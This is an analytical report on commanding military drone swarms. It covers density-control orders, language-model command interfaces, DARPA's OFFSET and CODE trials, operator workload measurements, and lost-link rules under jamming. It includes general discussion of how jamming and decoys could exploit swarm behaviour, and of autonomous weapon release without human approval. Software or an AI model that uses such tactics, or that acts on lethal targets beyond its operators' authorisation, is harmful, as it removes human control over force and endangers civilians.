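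An order of this kind does not specify the number of vehicles, so it remains valid when some leave to refuel. But it works only if vehicles can communicate fairly reliably and with little overhead with those nearby, locate their neighbours, and move in roughly the direction of the arrow. The method is therefore unsuitable for opening doors or working in cramped spaces. Some orders also make no sense on some maps. Beal's example is a swarm of boats in Boston Harbor, where islands and peninsulas get in the way of a triangular formation.

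Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues let the operator draw where the swarm should spend its time. On a touchscreen map, the operator paints areas to explore in blue and areas to avoid in green. The software then describes the drawing as a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, much as sound can be broken down into tones. It does the same for a map of where the drones have been, and measures the mismatch between the two. Leaving out a constant factor, the formula is:

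E = Σ Λₖ (cₖ − φₖ)²

Here φₖ is the strength of wave *k* in the drawing, and cₖ is its strength in the map of where the drones have spent their time. The weights Λₖ make broad features count for more than fine ones. Each drone chooses its movements to reduce E, so if the operator gives the school twice the importance of the church, the swarm will tend to spend twice as long at the school. The drawing does not include the number of drones, and cₖ is an average over all of them, so the same drawing works for a swarm of any size. Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues call this a scale-invariant specification.

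To coordinate, the drones exchange their values of cₖ. With ten waves in each direction of a flat map, each drone shares 100 numbers, however many drones there are. A drone can use values from any other drone it can reach, not just its neighbours. A drone that receives nothing continues to follow the drawing by itself, but it no longer knows which places the others have covered.

In simulation, swarms of 10, 25 and 50 rovers all matched the same drawing after about 20 minutes. When a simulated electromagnetic pulse disabled 25 rovers in a swarm of 50, the other 25 spread out over both target areas again without a new order. The operator can therefore give the same order to swarms of different sizes, but cannot expect the same result, because larger swarms found more of the objects hidden on the map.

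There is much less evidence from real robots. At an OFFSET field exercise in December 2019, four rovers followed an operator's drawings, and two continued after hardware problems stopped the others. The rovers also kept covering the area through long network failures. Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues cannot yet explain why this worked so well, but suspect that a map of where to search changes slowly enough for old information to remain useful. Conditions in a fight would change faster, and *A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control* presents a simulated game for testing people under such conditions. In the game, two swarms try to capture each other's members, and their sizes fluctuate rapidly.

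Density control has two weaknesses for the survey of ten buildings. It measures the time drones spend at each building, not whether they have filmed every wall, so it never marks the school as finished. It also does not strictly keep drones out of areas they should avoid. The formula penalizes time spent in a green area but does not forbid it, and ten waves across a town one kilometre wide blur any detail smaller than about 100 metres. To keep the drones away from a hospital, an operator would need a separate barrier, like the one the software already uses to keep them inside the operating area.

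### Orders in ordinary language

The Pentagon's 2026 contest is for systems that would let operators give orders in plain speech or text instead of using menus and drawings. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can turn a sentence into a list of tasks for other software to carry out. *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* describes a system of this general type for one drone or a small group. The operator gives a high-level command, AI software turns it into a structured set of tasks, and the drones carry these out using predefined actions. The system shows the operator how it has interpreted the command and how the work is progressing.

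Restricting the software to predefined actions prevents it from ordering a manoeuvre that the drones cannot fly, but it can still give a valid order for the wrong thing. If an operator asks for "the ten buildings around the school" and the software marks ten on the wrong side of the road, the auction will divide those buildings among the drones as usual. Route planning and collision avoidance will also work normally, and no later step will reveal the mistake.

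Feedback can prevent such a mistake only if the operator sees how the software has interpreted the order before the drones set off. For the survey, the software could outline the ten buildings on the map and wait for approval. A five-second check would lengthen a 15-second order to 20 seconds, but it would cover every drone involved. Showing the interpretation is a good design aim, but how much protection it gives depends on how often the software misreads orders and how often the operator notices. If, hypothetically, the software misread one order in 20, an operator who gave 40 orders an hour would have to catch two misreadings in that time.

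### How much of the goal the software chooses

When a swarm is ordered to survey ten buildings, an auction assigns a drone to each building, and flocking rules set the distance between drones. Density control determines where each drone should be at a given moment, and a playbook supplies survey steps that someone wrote in advance. None of these methods lets the swarm abandon the survey and watch the roads out of town instead. Beal's safety and maintenance layers can override an order for a particular vehicle, but they do not change the swarm's mission.

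In one simulation by Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, the drones came closer to choosing a goal themselves. Six drones were exploring two areas the user had drawn when they detected a point of interest, which the researchers had set to have a higher value than the drawn areas. The drones converged on that point and spent less time in the drawn areas. The researchers had fixed these values beforehand, and in the other experiments a detected point counted no more than a drawn area. But they want future swarms to update the target map automatically from what the drones sense, which would give the software some choice of intermediate goals.

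Language software could also gain goal-level authority, depending on how an order is worded. "Survey these ten buildings" is a tactic order whether the operator types it, says it or selects it from a menu. But to turn "find the launcher" into a list of tasks, the software must choose the tactics itself, and if it does so without the operator's approval, it has goal-level authority. That authority comes from a planner placed above the methods that assign and move the drones. Those methods can turn a group order into the movements of 100 drones without the planner.

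## What did DARPA's OFFSET trials show about one person and a hundred robots?

The fan-out experiments used simulated robots, but DARPA's OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tested physical swarms in mock towns where soldiers train for urban combat. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021, and both teams that built swarms for it concluded that one person can direct a hundred robots or more.

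### The programme and its mock towns

OFFSET's planners imagined a small infantry unit using a large group of air and ground robots in a city. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the goal as a set of swarm tactics that could implement a "swarm commander's intent". Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman led the program's two teams. Raytheon BBN's team, CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics), included Oregon State University and the company SIFT.

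The teams took part in six field exercises, numbered FX-0 to FX-6, with FX-5 cancelled because of the pandemic. In June 2019, the swarms had up to 30 minutes per run to find and isolate a mock city hall in an area of two city blocks, according to DARPA's *Teams Test Swarm Autonomy in Second Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2019). At Fort Campbell, Tennessee, in November 2021, the town had about 45 buildings and a mission could last three and a half hours.

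In the Fort Campbell scenario, an enemy force was developing a biological weapon somewhere in the town. The swarm had to scout the streets, isolate the main targets and then raid the buildings. Printed markers similar to QR codes stood for civilians, enemy fighters, bombs and pieces of intelligence. Some markers had a Bluetooth device that could "neutralise" a robot that came too close, and a robot with the right simulated payload could neutralise the marker. The robots had to read these markers, which is much easier than recognising a real person or bomb.

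### How CCAST turned a plan into movement

People planned much of a CCAST mission before it began. They chose tactics from a library, assigned them to places and arranged them in phases. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) explains that the team could then test and refine the plan with simulated vehicles.

Signals divided the plan into parts. When the operator triggered a signal, its tactics began, and others could start automatically once those finished. In a typical first phase, the swarm surveyed the outside of buildings to gather intelligence. This phase had a separate signal for each region of the town, which reduced the risk of collisions between drones flying to and from the launch area.

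The operator could also order tactics that were not in the plan. To survey a building, the operator pointed at it in a virtual-reality model of the town and selected the tactic. A central program called the dispatcher then picked nearby vehicles with the right equipment, such as forward-facing cameras for filming walls. The operator could override this choice by naming particular vehicles, or limit it to vehicles with a certain label. Each vehicle then planned its own route.

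The virtual-reality interface worked like a table-top model that the operator could turn, enlarge and move. It grouped vehicles by the tactic they were carrying out, so the operator mostly dealt with groups. The operator could point at a vehicle to see its battery level, equipment and current task. At Fort Campbell the operator wore the headset in an upstairs room with no view of the swarm.

### How often the operators were overloaded

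Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of the two CCAST operators at Fort Campbell, who usually took turns. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone and a noise meter recorded speech and background noise. Software used these data to estimate the operator's overall workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload.

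Twelve shifts produced 12,181 usable workload estimates, and 377 of them (3.1%) indicated overload. The paper gives 3.2%, which matches 377 divided by the 11,804 estimates of normal workload instead of by the total. At five seconds per estimate, the operators were overloaded for about 31 minutes in 17 hours.

Four of the twelve shifts took place in a hotel conference room on a rainy day, with only simulated vehicles. The table shows the other eight, which took place in the mock town. The percentages are calculated from the counts Adams and colleagues report.

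| Shift in November 2021 | Operator | Physical vehicles available | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | Second | 55 | 3.3% |
| 13th | First | 74 | 2.2% |
| 14th | First | 86 or 93 (the paper gives both) | 0.5% |
| 16th | Second | 91 | 7.7% |
| 17th, midday | Second | 118 planned, later 81 | 6.1% |
| 17th, afternoon | First | 31 | 0% |
| 18th, morning | Second | 27 | 2.3% |
| 18th, afternoon | Both (only the first measured) | 140 | 0% |

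Overload did not simply increase with the number of vehicles. The first operator was overloaded less often with about 90 vehicles than with 74. The second operator was overloaded more often in the larger shifts, but those shifts also had important visitors and serious technical failures. Two people and eight shifts are too few to separate the effect of the number of vehicles from the effects of the person and the day.

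The estimates also don't match what the operators said afterwards. The second operator accounted for 263 of the 300 overload estimates in the mock town, but recalled no shift in which overload had harmed performance. The first operator accounted for only 37, but described sometimes feeling "red lined".

### The launch of 16 November

DARPA had invited visitors to watch on 16 November, and CCAST wanted to send out every working vehicle at once and keep as many as possible moving for half an hour. It had 10 ground robots and 81 drones ready. At ten o'clock the second operator loaded the mission plan and started it within seconds. The plan's first part contained only eight tactics, each of which sent out several vehicles.

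At 15 seconds each, the operator would have needed nearly 23 minutes to give 91 vehicles their first instructions one by one. CCAST's drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, so the first would have been returning before the last left.

Many vehicles soon got in one another's way. A blocked vehicle first tried to find a new path on its own. If that failed, the operator could order a "nudge", which made a drone climb before planning another route. Operators usually gave the vehicles time to get clear by themselves, but with visitors watching, this operator stepped in early. The operator's workload rose while writing new orders to clear the launch area and send out more vehicles.

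The operator's estimated workload peaked at 70 out of 100 at 10:07. By then the operator was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked, and whether the ones coming back had finished their tasks or been neutralised. Enemy markers had neutralised so many vehicles that the number in action fell steeply. At about 10:15, a team member walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device that revived neutralised drones, while others changed batteries. Meanwhile the operator prepared the next orders, including 14 tactics issued within about a minute. Shortly before the visitors left, the operator issued another order meant to send out close to 60 vehicles.

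In the first 35 minutes, 74 different physical vehicles went out, many more than once. In that time, 70 of the 432 workload estimates (16.2%) showed overload. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and overload fell to 4.7% of estimates. The 103 vehicles deployed during the shift include simulated ones.

Stress may account for some of the estimated overload. The operator reported the highest possible stress level 15 minutes before the start. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that stress raises heart rate and breathing, and that the software probably counted this as physical work. During the longest overload of the shift, which lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, the operator was counting which vehicles were active, neutralised or in need of a battery. The estimate of physical workload was very high, although the operator was not exerting much effort.

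### What took up the operators' attention

The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on 17 November, when hardly anything was moving. The team's LTE network, which uses mobile phone technology, kept failing, and restarting it meant restarting all the vehicles and the dispatcher too. The second operator managed to order a test flight of two drones. The team then switched to 30 simulated vehicles, and the operator became overloaded while trying to give them orders through a system that was still faulty.

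Later in that shift, the operator started the mission plan with 81 physical vehicles in strong wind, but the display did not show where they were. Older drones began to fall out of the sky, probably because gusts tilted them further than their software allowed. Colleagues urged the operator to bring the rest back, but the operator could not do so until the position data returned a few minutes later. These episodes suggest that failures can create more work for an operator than a large swarm that is working properly.

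When the system worked, writing new tactics added the most to the operator's workload, especially if the operator had to pick out particular vehicles. One operator called this "not only tedious, but error prone". Before ordering a survey, the operator had to check vehicles one by one to find enough with the right equipment. When operators could not rely on the dispatcher to find them, they had no attention left for higher-level tasks.

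The first operator's "red lined" moments came from the same problem. The dispatcher didn't distinguish between physical and simulated drones when assigning them to an order. The operator once had to select only simulated drones from the launch area by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew. The operator also recalled giving orders when the position data were at least half a minute old, which felt like "flying blind".

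Placing a single vehicle precisely also took a lot of work. To neutralise some markers, a ground robot had to stop within a few feet of the right spot, and the operator had to allow for errors in the positions of both the robot and the marker. Some markers required several robots at once, which resembles the box-pushing task that Sycara and Lewis used as an example of operator effort growing faster than the number of robots.

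Mission plans, by contrast, took little effort to run. The first operator found the start of a mission nerve-racking but said that the operator was "not really doing a lot" at that point. However, the interface offered no real way to change a plan during the mission. When the swarm found something unexpected, the operator usually had to write new tactics. CCAST's method therefore required the most attention when events differed from what people had foreseen.

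### Can one person supervise a hundred robots?

Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* says one person can "absolutely" supervise that many robots. In it, Adams compares the operator to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it, and says one person could not drive that many vehicles individually. Her team's results support the quarterback comparison better than they support the figure of more than 100 robots.

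No single operator sent out 100 physical vehicles in any shift with workload data. The 16 November shift passed 100 only by including simulated vehicles, which could not block one another and always carried out their orders. The team had planned to use 118 physical vehicles in the 17 November shift, but the network failed. The largest shift, on the afternoon of 18 November, had 140 physical and 50 simulated vehicles. Two operators divided CCAST's part of the town and together deployed 110 of the 190 vehicles.

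The first operator said that sharing the swarm lowered the workload, but the second said that sharing increased it, because they had to discuss possible conflicts and work out which of them had caused something to happen near the boundary between their areas. Adding operators therefore creates some coordination work even when each has a separate area.

The "one person" also had help. In most shifts, only the operator gave the vehicles orders, but many other people set out the vehicles, changed batteries, revived neutralised drones, watched for accidents and ran the dispatcher. Another team member was responsible for choosing the plan and tactics, and might tell the operator by radio to survey a certain building, so at times the operator was turning someone else's decisions into orders. Real soldiers would also have commanders, but the workload figures do not cover one person making all the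 decisions as well as entering them.

Both operators had worked on the project since 2017 and helped develop the system. They used the interface for three to eight hours a week and were experienced video game players. Their results show what experts can do, and soldiers with ordinary training might find it considerably harder.

The first operator considered vision the largest part of the workload and gave it a weight of 35%, but Adams and colleagues did not measure visual workload because the operators could not wear an eye tracker under the headset. They instead used an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. This average could not rise when an operator was searching a crowded display for blocked or missing vehicles. The noise meter also stopped recording during every shift, and some shifts had no speech data. The 3.1% is therefore a rough estimate. It could be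 too high because stress raised it, or too low because short bursts of visual work could not.

The study provides little evidence of how well the swarm did its job. Adams and colleagues write that the operators completed their missions successfully, but the researchers measured workload and did not compare results for different numbers of vehicles. An operator's workload can be comfortable because the software is handling the swarm well or because the operator has stopped noticing vehicles that need help.

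CCAST also designed its interface for an operator close to the battlefield, with reliable links and little delay. The vehicles needed a clear line of sight to the network's base station and sometimes lost contact, but nobody was jamming them. The trials therefore tested the argument from limited attention and were not designed to show what a swarm can do without its operator.

Even with these reservations, the evidence goes well beyond the earlier simulations. A single expert launched dozens of physical vehicles within minutes and redirected them for hours in a real built-up area, and the expert's estimated workload was usually normal. Lee and colleagues found that setting waypoints for 12 robots was at or over people's limits, which shows how much the expert relied on giving orders to the group.

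### The Northrop Grumman team

The second team used the same building blocks. Its operator drew symbols on a map with a mouse or stylus, for example a circle to order a scan from overhead. The software recognised the symbol, and the operator could then adjust the tactic's settings. The operator could also connect symbols with lines so that one tactic began when another had succeeded, or add a tactic that would start only if an earlier one failed.

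Taranta and colleagues describe one plan the team used to begin a mission at Fort Campbell. Three fixed-wing drones started scanning the town from above. A minute later, quadcopters began scanning three areas the operator had drawn, and after another minute, ground robots set off for two zones along a marked route. The plan needed nine tactics, three of which were timers. A central program assigned the robots by auction. The team preferred this to a decentralized auction because it made clearer which robots would act and reduced radio traffic.

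Taranta and colleagues report that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Williamson, Taranta and colleagues (2023), in *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces*, report that missions normally used 40 drones and 20 ground robots, while stress tests used nearly 100 vehicles. They judged that the operator could still command the swarm effectively in the stress tests, but they based this on observation and users' comments, not on sensors like those Adams and colleagues used.

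Northrop Grumman's team also used more than one person to run its swarm. A swarm commander made the plan and changed it during the mission, while a swarm operator entered the orders. A third person monitored the network and the condition of individual robots, and a fourth ran the launch area with eight or nine helpers. In normal operations, a field operator with an augmented-reality headset could also order robots to scan a building by drawing a symbol in the air. Taranta and colleagues settled on the main roles after finding how much responsibility one person could handle.

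Individual robots still needed attention, but both teams gave orders to particular robots only in exceptional cases. The operator could draw a loop around certain robots and give an order to them alone, for example when something near a training building needed a closer look and suitable robots were already nearby. If a robot developed a fault, the operator on Northrop Grumman's team could pass the problem to the person monitoring the robots.

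Reliable radios and charged batteries mattered as much as the interface. In the 2020 exercise, the team had up to 80 robots online but could give tasks to only a few at a time because of communication problems. The swarm found only about 20% of the markers. By 2021, the team had its mesh network working and kept a supply of charged batteries, and in one run the swarm found more than 600 markers in the first 20 minutes. A contractor demonstrated a trailer that could store, launch and recharge up to 80 drones, but it had only two landing pads and would have struggled to launch many at once.

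The interface worked best for its regular operator, whose handwriting was used to train the software. It often misread visitors' symbols, and many visitors asked for buttons instead. Williamson and colleagues argue that training the software for each new user would solve this. As with CCAST, the best evidence comes from people who knew the system very well.

The team also mostly took part in only the first phase of the mission, deployment and reconnaissance, because its ground robots could not determine their positions accurately enough to enter buildings. It used 13 different tactics in the whole exercise. Taranta and colleagues expected that robots with better navigation would have needed more, especially for coordinated assaults.

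### Who chose the tactics

In both teams, people chose the swarm's tactics before or during the mission. The software selected vehicles, planned routes and started the next tactic when a condition in the plan was met. It also had some fixed reactions that kept the swarm running but did not involve choosing between tactics. In CCAST's swarm, for example, a drone with a low battery could hand its task to another, and a neutralised ground robot drove to a medic if the swarm had found one.

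Neither team gave its swarm an order that stated only the objective, such as "find the biological weapon." CCAST's swarm looked for clues in the first phase, and people used what it found to decide where to send it in the second. In these trials, people translated the commander's intent into tactics before the software received it, although DARPA's phrase about implementing that intent could suggest that the software did more.

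The trials therefore support the claim that group orders make large swarms manageable, at least for experts with working radio links. They barely test whether the software needs goal-level authority, since both teams managed without it. The workload data give one reason to try it, because writing new tactics was among the operators' most demanding tasks, and software that chose the next tactic might spare them some of that work. But much of CCAST's workload came from selecting vehicles by hand and clearing blockages, and a more reliable dispatcher could reduce both without choosing any tactics.

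## What can a swarm do when it loses contact with its operator?

Radio failures disrupted several OFFSET runs, but nobody was jamming the swarms, and the operators could usually wait for the network to come back. In a war, the enemy may decide when a link fails and for how long. What the swarm can still do depends on which links have failed and what people decided beforehand.

### The operator's link and the links between drones

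A swarm usually depends on two kinds of radio link. One carries orders from the operator to the swarm and pictures and reports back. The other connects the drones to one another so they can divide up tasks and avoid collisions. Either can fail while the other still works.

A jammer transmits noise that drowns out the signal at the receiver. The survey *UAV Traffic Management* (2022) distinguishes spot jamming, which blocks a single frequency, from barrage jamming, which covers a wide band but needs a lot of power. A sweep jammer jumps from one frequency to the next, so it needs only about as much power as a spot jammer, but it lets some data through.

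Short links are harder to jam than long ones because, in open space, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose the operator is 2 km from the drones, the drones are 100 metres apart and a jammer is 1 km away, all transmitting with the same power and similar antennas. At the drones, the jammer's signal is four times as strong as the operator's but a hundredth as strong as a neighbouring drone's. Bradford Tousley, who directed the DARPA office that ran CODE, made a similar point in an interview for Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), contrasting jamming a link over 1,000 miles with jamming one between two missiles that fly perhaps 300 metres apart.

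The links between drones can still fail. Swarms often use the 2.4 GHz band, where jamming can quickly disrupt them, according to *Towards Secure Wireless Mesh Networks for UAV Swarm Connectivity* (2021). Links also weaken without jamming when drones spread out to search a large area. If drones relay messages for one another, one broken link can cut off many of them, which *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) describes as a cascade. In the town, losing a relay drone above the church could split the swarm in two, and both halves might then survey the school.

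If only the operator's link fails, the drones can still hold auctions, take over a crashed drone's jobs and share information about the launcher, but nobody can correct or withdraw their orders. If only the links between drones fail, a computer beside the operator can coordinate them, provided it can reach each one.

If a drone loses contact with both its operator and the other drones, it has only its stored orders and its own sensors. It can still finish a task such as filming a wall, and keep its distance from any drone it can see. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026), a review of research on mixed swarms, notes that drones coordinate less efficiently without messages. A drone could estimate what the others are doing, but *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) warns that predicting everything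 the others observe takes too much computation in a large swarm.

### How much a thin link can carry

Jamming, terrain or distance can cut or severely limit the link between an operator and a swarm, a condition called denied communications. A severely limited link can still carry useful data. Video from 100 drones at 2 Mbit/s each needs 200 Mbit/s, but reports of each drone's position, battery level and current job, at 1 kbit/s each, need only 0.1 Mbit/s in total. In an article on army communications, Breaking Defense (2018) compared relying on such data when video cannot get through to following a ball game through symbols on a diagram.

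CODE's developers had to plan for a link back to the commander of no more than 50 kbit/s, roughly the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. A single 2 Mbit/s video stream would need 40 times that. But Scharre calculated that the link could carry a still picture of 10 to 20 kilobytes every two to three seconds. He wrote that an untrained person could recognise a military vehicle in such a picture.

If each of 100 drones sent a 1-kbit status report every second, the reports would need 100 kbit/s, twice CODE's limit. Sending them every ten seconds instead would use 10 kbit/s and leave room for a 20-kilobyte picture every four seconds. Pictures would then arrive faster than an operator who needed 15 seconds for each one could judge them.

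Orders need even less capacity. If an approval or a stop order fits into 1,000 bits, a link of 100 bits per second can deliver it in ten seconds, though that link would be too slow for anyone to pilot a drone. As jamming gets worse, the operator would lose video first, then still pictures and regular reports, and finally the ability to send a short order.

### What each lost-link rule costs

A lost-link rule determines what a drone or swarm does when it loses contact with its operator. One common way to detect the loss is a heartbeat, a short signal sent at regular intervals. If no heartbeat arrives for a set time, the software treats the link as lost. A short limit may set off the rule by accident when a drone flies behind a building, but a longer limit means the drone flies unsupervised for longer before the rule applies.

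Drones can monitor one another in the same way. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) proposes a design in which the swarm drops a drone whose heartbeat has stopped and divides that drone's search area among the others.

A drone with no suitable rule for losing contact can crash. *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* (2024) describes tests in which a Crazyflie, a very small drone without a safe mode, crashed when it lost its link during an automated flight. When a person was flying it by hand, it kept following the last command until a new one arrived.

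The table compares five rules, which designers can also combine.

| Lost-link rule | What it costs | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch point | The swarm abandons its mission | A brief burst of jamming can clear the sky, and the returning drones may reveal the launch point |
| Hold position | The drones use up their batteries without making progress | The drones become easier targets, and the enemy has time to move |
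| Finish the last programmed task | The swarm ignores new events | The enemy can move whatever the drones are looking for |
| Continue towards the objective and replan | The operator cannot correct mistakes | The enemy can mislead the software while no person is checking |
| Stop when a timer runs out | The swarm may leave work unfinished | The enemy can end the mission by jamming for long enough |

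Finishing the last programmed task is a sensible rule for the survey of ten buildings because the buildings will not move. The rule works badly for finding the launcher, which could drive past a drone that is still filming the school.

Returning home is safer for people on the ground but easy to exploit. Drones like CCAST's fly for 10 to 20 minutes, so if ten seconds of jamming sent them home halfway through a flight, they would need fresh batteries before starting again. If they held position for a short time before returning, brief interference would not send them home.

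Replanning offers the best chance of finding a moving launcher during a long outage, but no operator can catch the software's mistakes. For example, an enemy could park a decoy launcher at the far end of the town and then start jamming. The software might send 30 drones after the decoy, which an operator might have recognised in a picture. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the policy group ARI, argues that autonomy is most useful when communications are denied, but that there is then no human fail-safe. AI models can also fail without warning in conditions unlike those in their training.

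A timer limits how long a swarm that has lost contact can continue a mistake. It needs only a clock on each drone, so it works even if every radio link has failed. A timer can also apply to a single permission. For example, permission to attack could expire after two minutes unless the operator renews it. Jamming would then stop the attacks once the permission expired, whereas if the drones needed an order to stop, jamming would block that order and the attacks would continue. However, an enemy could also use jamming to prevent authorised attacks. Designers also have to decide what the drones do when the timer runs out, since a drone in the air cannot just switch itself off.

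Rules for individual drones can conflict within a swarm. If half the drones lose contact with the operator and return while the others wait for them, a survey may stall even though half the swarm is still in contact. A drone that still has contact can prevent this by relaying the operator's orders to the rest, as long as the links between drones work.

### What DARPA wanted from CODE

DARPA invited proposals for CODE in April 2014. It wanted existing surveillance and attack drones to work in teams despite jamming and poor communications, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014). The three planned phases had a combined budget of $54.3 million.

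In 2015, most military drones needed a pilot and a sensor operator in constant control. That year, in *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams*, DARPA said it wanted one person to be able to command six or more aircraft. The aircraft would assess the situation and recommend what the team should do, and the supervisor would approve or reject the recommendation, or ask for more information. DARPA also wanted the software to withstand disruptions to communications, but did not explain there what the aircraft should do if they received no answer from the supervisor.

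By 2016 Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, the two main contractors on DARPA's CODE programme, had about 20 autonomous behaviours to work with. DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps* (2016) describes a prototype interface that let a commander circle some aircraft on the display, name them Group 1 and tell them to search an area. The software divided the search among them and gave their earlier tasks to the other aircraft. Rules that people had set before the mission determined whether the software carried out the new plan at once or waited for approval.

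The contractors then flew two real aircraft alongside four virtual ones at China Lake, California, GovConWire reported. Their demonstrations included navigating without GPS and adapting to the loss of aircraft. In *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), DARPA said the flights had exceeded their objectives, but it described those objectives as setting up the infrastructure. DARPA chose Raytheon to complete the software.

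### The tests at Yuma

The main tests took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. In a three-week series in 2018, up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft stood in for strike aircraft. A commander first gave them objectives and supervised them. *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (DARPA, 2018) reports that when communications became poor or failed, the aircraft kept to the mission plan and pursued its objectives "without live human direction". They searched for and attacked planned and unexpected targets protected by simulated air defences. The programme manager, Scott Wierzbanowski, said that communications and GPS had both been unavailable "for extended periods".

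In February 2019, six real RQ-23 Tigersharks flew with up to 14 virtual aircraft in four demonstration runs, according to DARPA (2019). They faced virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft meant to eventually use CODE, so the test team scaled the threats to match.

The loss of communications was probably simulated too. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the test network, which had software switches for cutting off communications and GPS. If the Yuma team used these switches, the tests showed how the software behaved when messages did not arrive, but not how well the radios would resist a real jammer.

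DARPA reported that the aircraft met their objectives, but its announcements about Yuma include no measurements to support this, such as how many targets the aircraft found or missed, how often they chose the wrong one, or how long the outages lasted. The announcements also do not compare CODE with an older lost-link rule. The tests are therefore evidence that a small team could keep working without its operator, but not of how well or how reliably it did so.

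### What the aircraft decided in silence

DARPA's descriptions suggest that "mission plan intent" meant the aircraft stored the commander's objectives and could change their plan to achieve them, though DARPA did not define the term. Previously, according to DARPA, a drone that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission. In the town, a drone following that rule would keep filming the school while the launcher drove past. CODE's approach would let some drones follow the launcher while others took over filming the school.

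At Yuma, the aircraft divided the work and made what DARPA called "coordinated tactical decisions" in response to threats and new targets. This gave CODE's software some goal-level authority and went further than OFFSET, where people chose the tactics. People still determined much of what the software could do. They set the objectives, and Jean-Charles Ledé, who managed CODE in its earlier phases, described its concept as "play-based tactics", in which developers can write new tactics for new missions. DARPA did not publish how the software chose between a new target and its existing objectives, so it is unclear how much judgment this required.

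### What DARPA published about weapon release

DARPA's statements about weapons were ambiguous. In its 2015 description, a supervisor would approve or reject the team's proposed actions, but the aircraft would also engage targets "as appropriate under established rules of engagement".

Scharre describes two DARPA videos that differ in the same way. In the first, from May 2016, an operator drew a box on a map and ordered a group of aircraft to find and destroy all anti-aircraft guns inside it. The operator confirmed what the aircraft had found and had to approve each strike separately. For one strike, the software reported 90% confidence that it had found an SA-12 missile system. It also showed a photograph and the area of likely damage, with a hospital just outside that area.

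In the second video, two teams flew towards a missile site that a person had chosen. An urgent new target appeared, and one team turned to attack it. Scharre took this to mean that the aircraft had permission to attack the new target under supervision, without asking again.

The technical requirements did not settle the matter either. DARPA asked for target images that would let the commander exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase comes from the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which does not ban them. Tousley told Scharre that "that final decision is with humans, period", but thought the rules of engagement would determine whether a person had to approve every target. He acknowledged that a swarm might attack the wrong target, and said he worried most about whether anyone could test such systems well enough to trust them.

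At Yuma, nobody could have approved an unexpected target while the link was completely down. The software must have either waited for contact to return or acted on permission that people had given in advance. DARPA did not say which, and it mentioned no live weapons.

### Where the software went

The US Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, took over CODE in 2019 and built a collection of the software's algorithms for other parts of the military to use. On 28 October 2020 the drone manufacturer General Atomics used CODE to fly a jet-powered Avenger drone for more than two hours. According to GA-ASI (2020), the Avenger and five virtual aircraft searched for other aircraft using behaviours the company had added. An operator set the objectives, and the software coordinated the search.

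The War Zone's *General Atomics Avenger Drone Flew An Autonomous Air-To-Air Mission* reports that the operator's instructions reached the aircraft by radio. The company did not present the flight as a test of lost communications and gave no measure of how well the search worked. The flight is therefore better evidence that engineers could adapt CODE to another aircraft than that a swarm can work without its operator.

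### Keeping the operator connected

An army can also try to keep the link working instead of preparing drones to operate without it. Russian and Ukrainian forces now do this with fibre-optic cables. The drone unrolls a thin cable behind it as it flies, and the cable carries the pilot's commands and clear video, so there is no radio link to jam. Russia first used such drones in large numbers in August 2024, against Ukrainian forces in its Kursk region, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. They have since become common on both sides. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that they make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

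The range of fiber-optic drones is improving but remains limited. The Atlantic Council puts it at more than 30 km, and at about 40 km for one Ukrainian model. Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026) reports that a Chinese company sells reels of up to 100 km in Russia, but this does not show that a drone can fly that far with one. The drone has to carry the whole reel, which limits its range and payload, according to dekoder's *Glasfaser-Drohne* (2026). Experts quoted by the Ukrainian news channel 24 Канал in *Вони дуже маленькі* say that soldiers can also cut the cable or stop small drones with nets.

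Fibre for a whole swarm is also expensive. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine*, which relays a report in the *Financial Times*, puts the price of high-quality fibre at nearly $30 per kilometre, up from about $4. The founder of a Ukrainian drone company said 30 km could cost nearly $1,000. At that price, cable for 100 drones would cost almost $100,000. Some manufacturers are already turning to wireless systems and Starlink satellite terminals, which cost about $300.

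In a town, drones that circle buildings and cross one another's paths would also probably snag or tangle their cables. Even if the cables stayed clear, one operator would still lack the time to redirect 100 drones one by one as events unfold. A computer on the ground could coordinate the drones through the cables, but then software would again be directing the individual drones.

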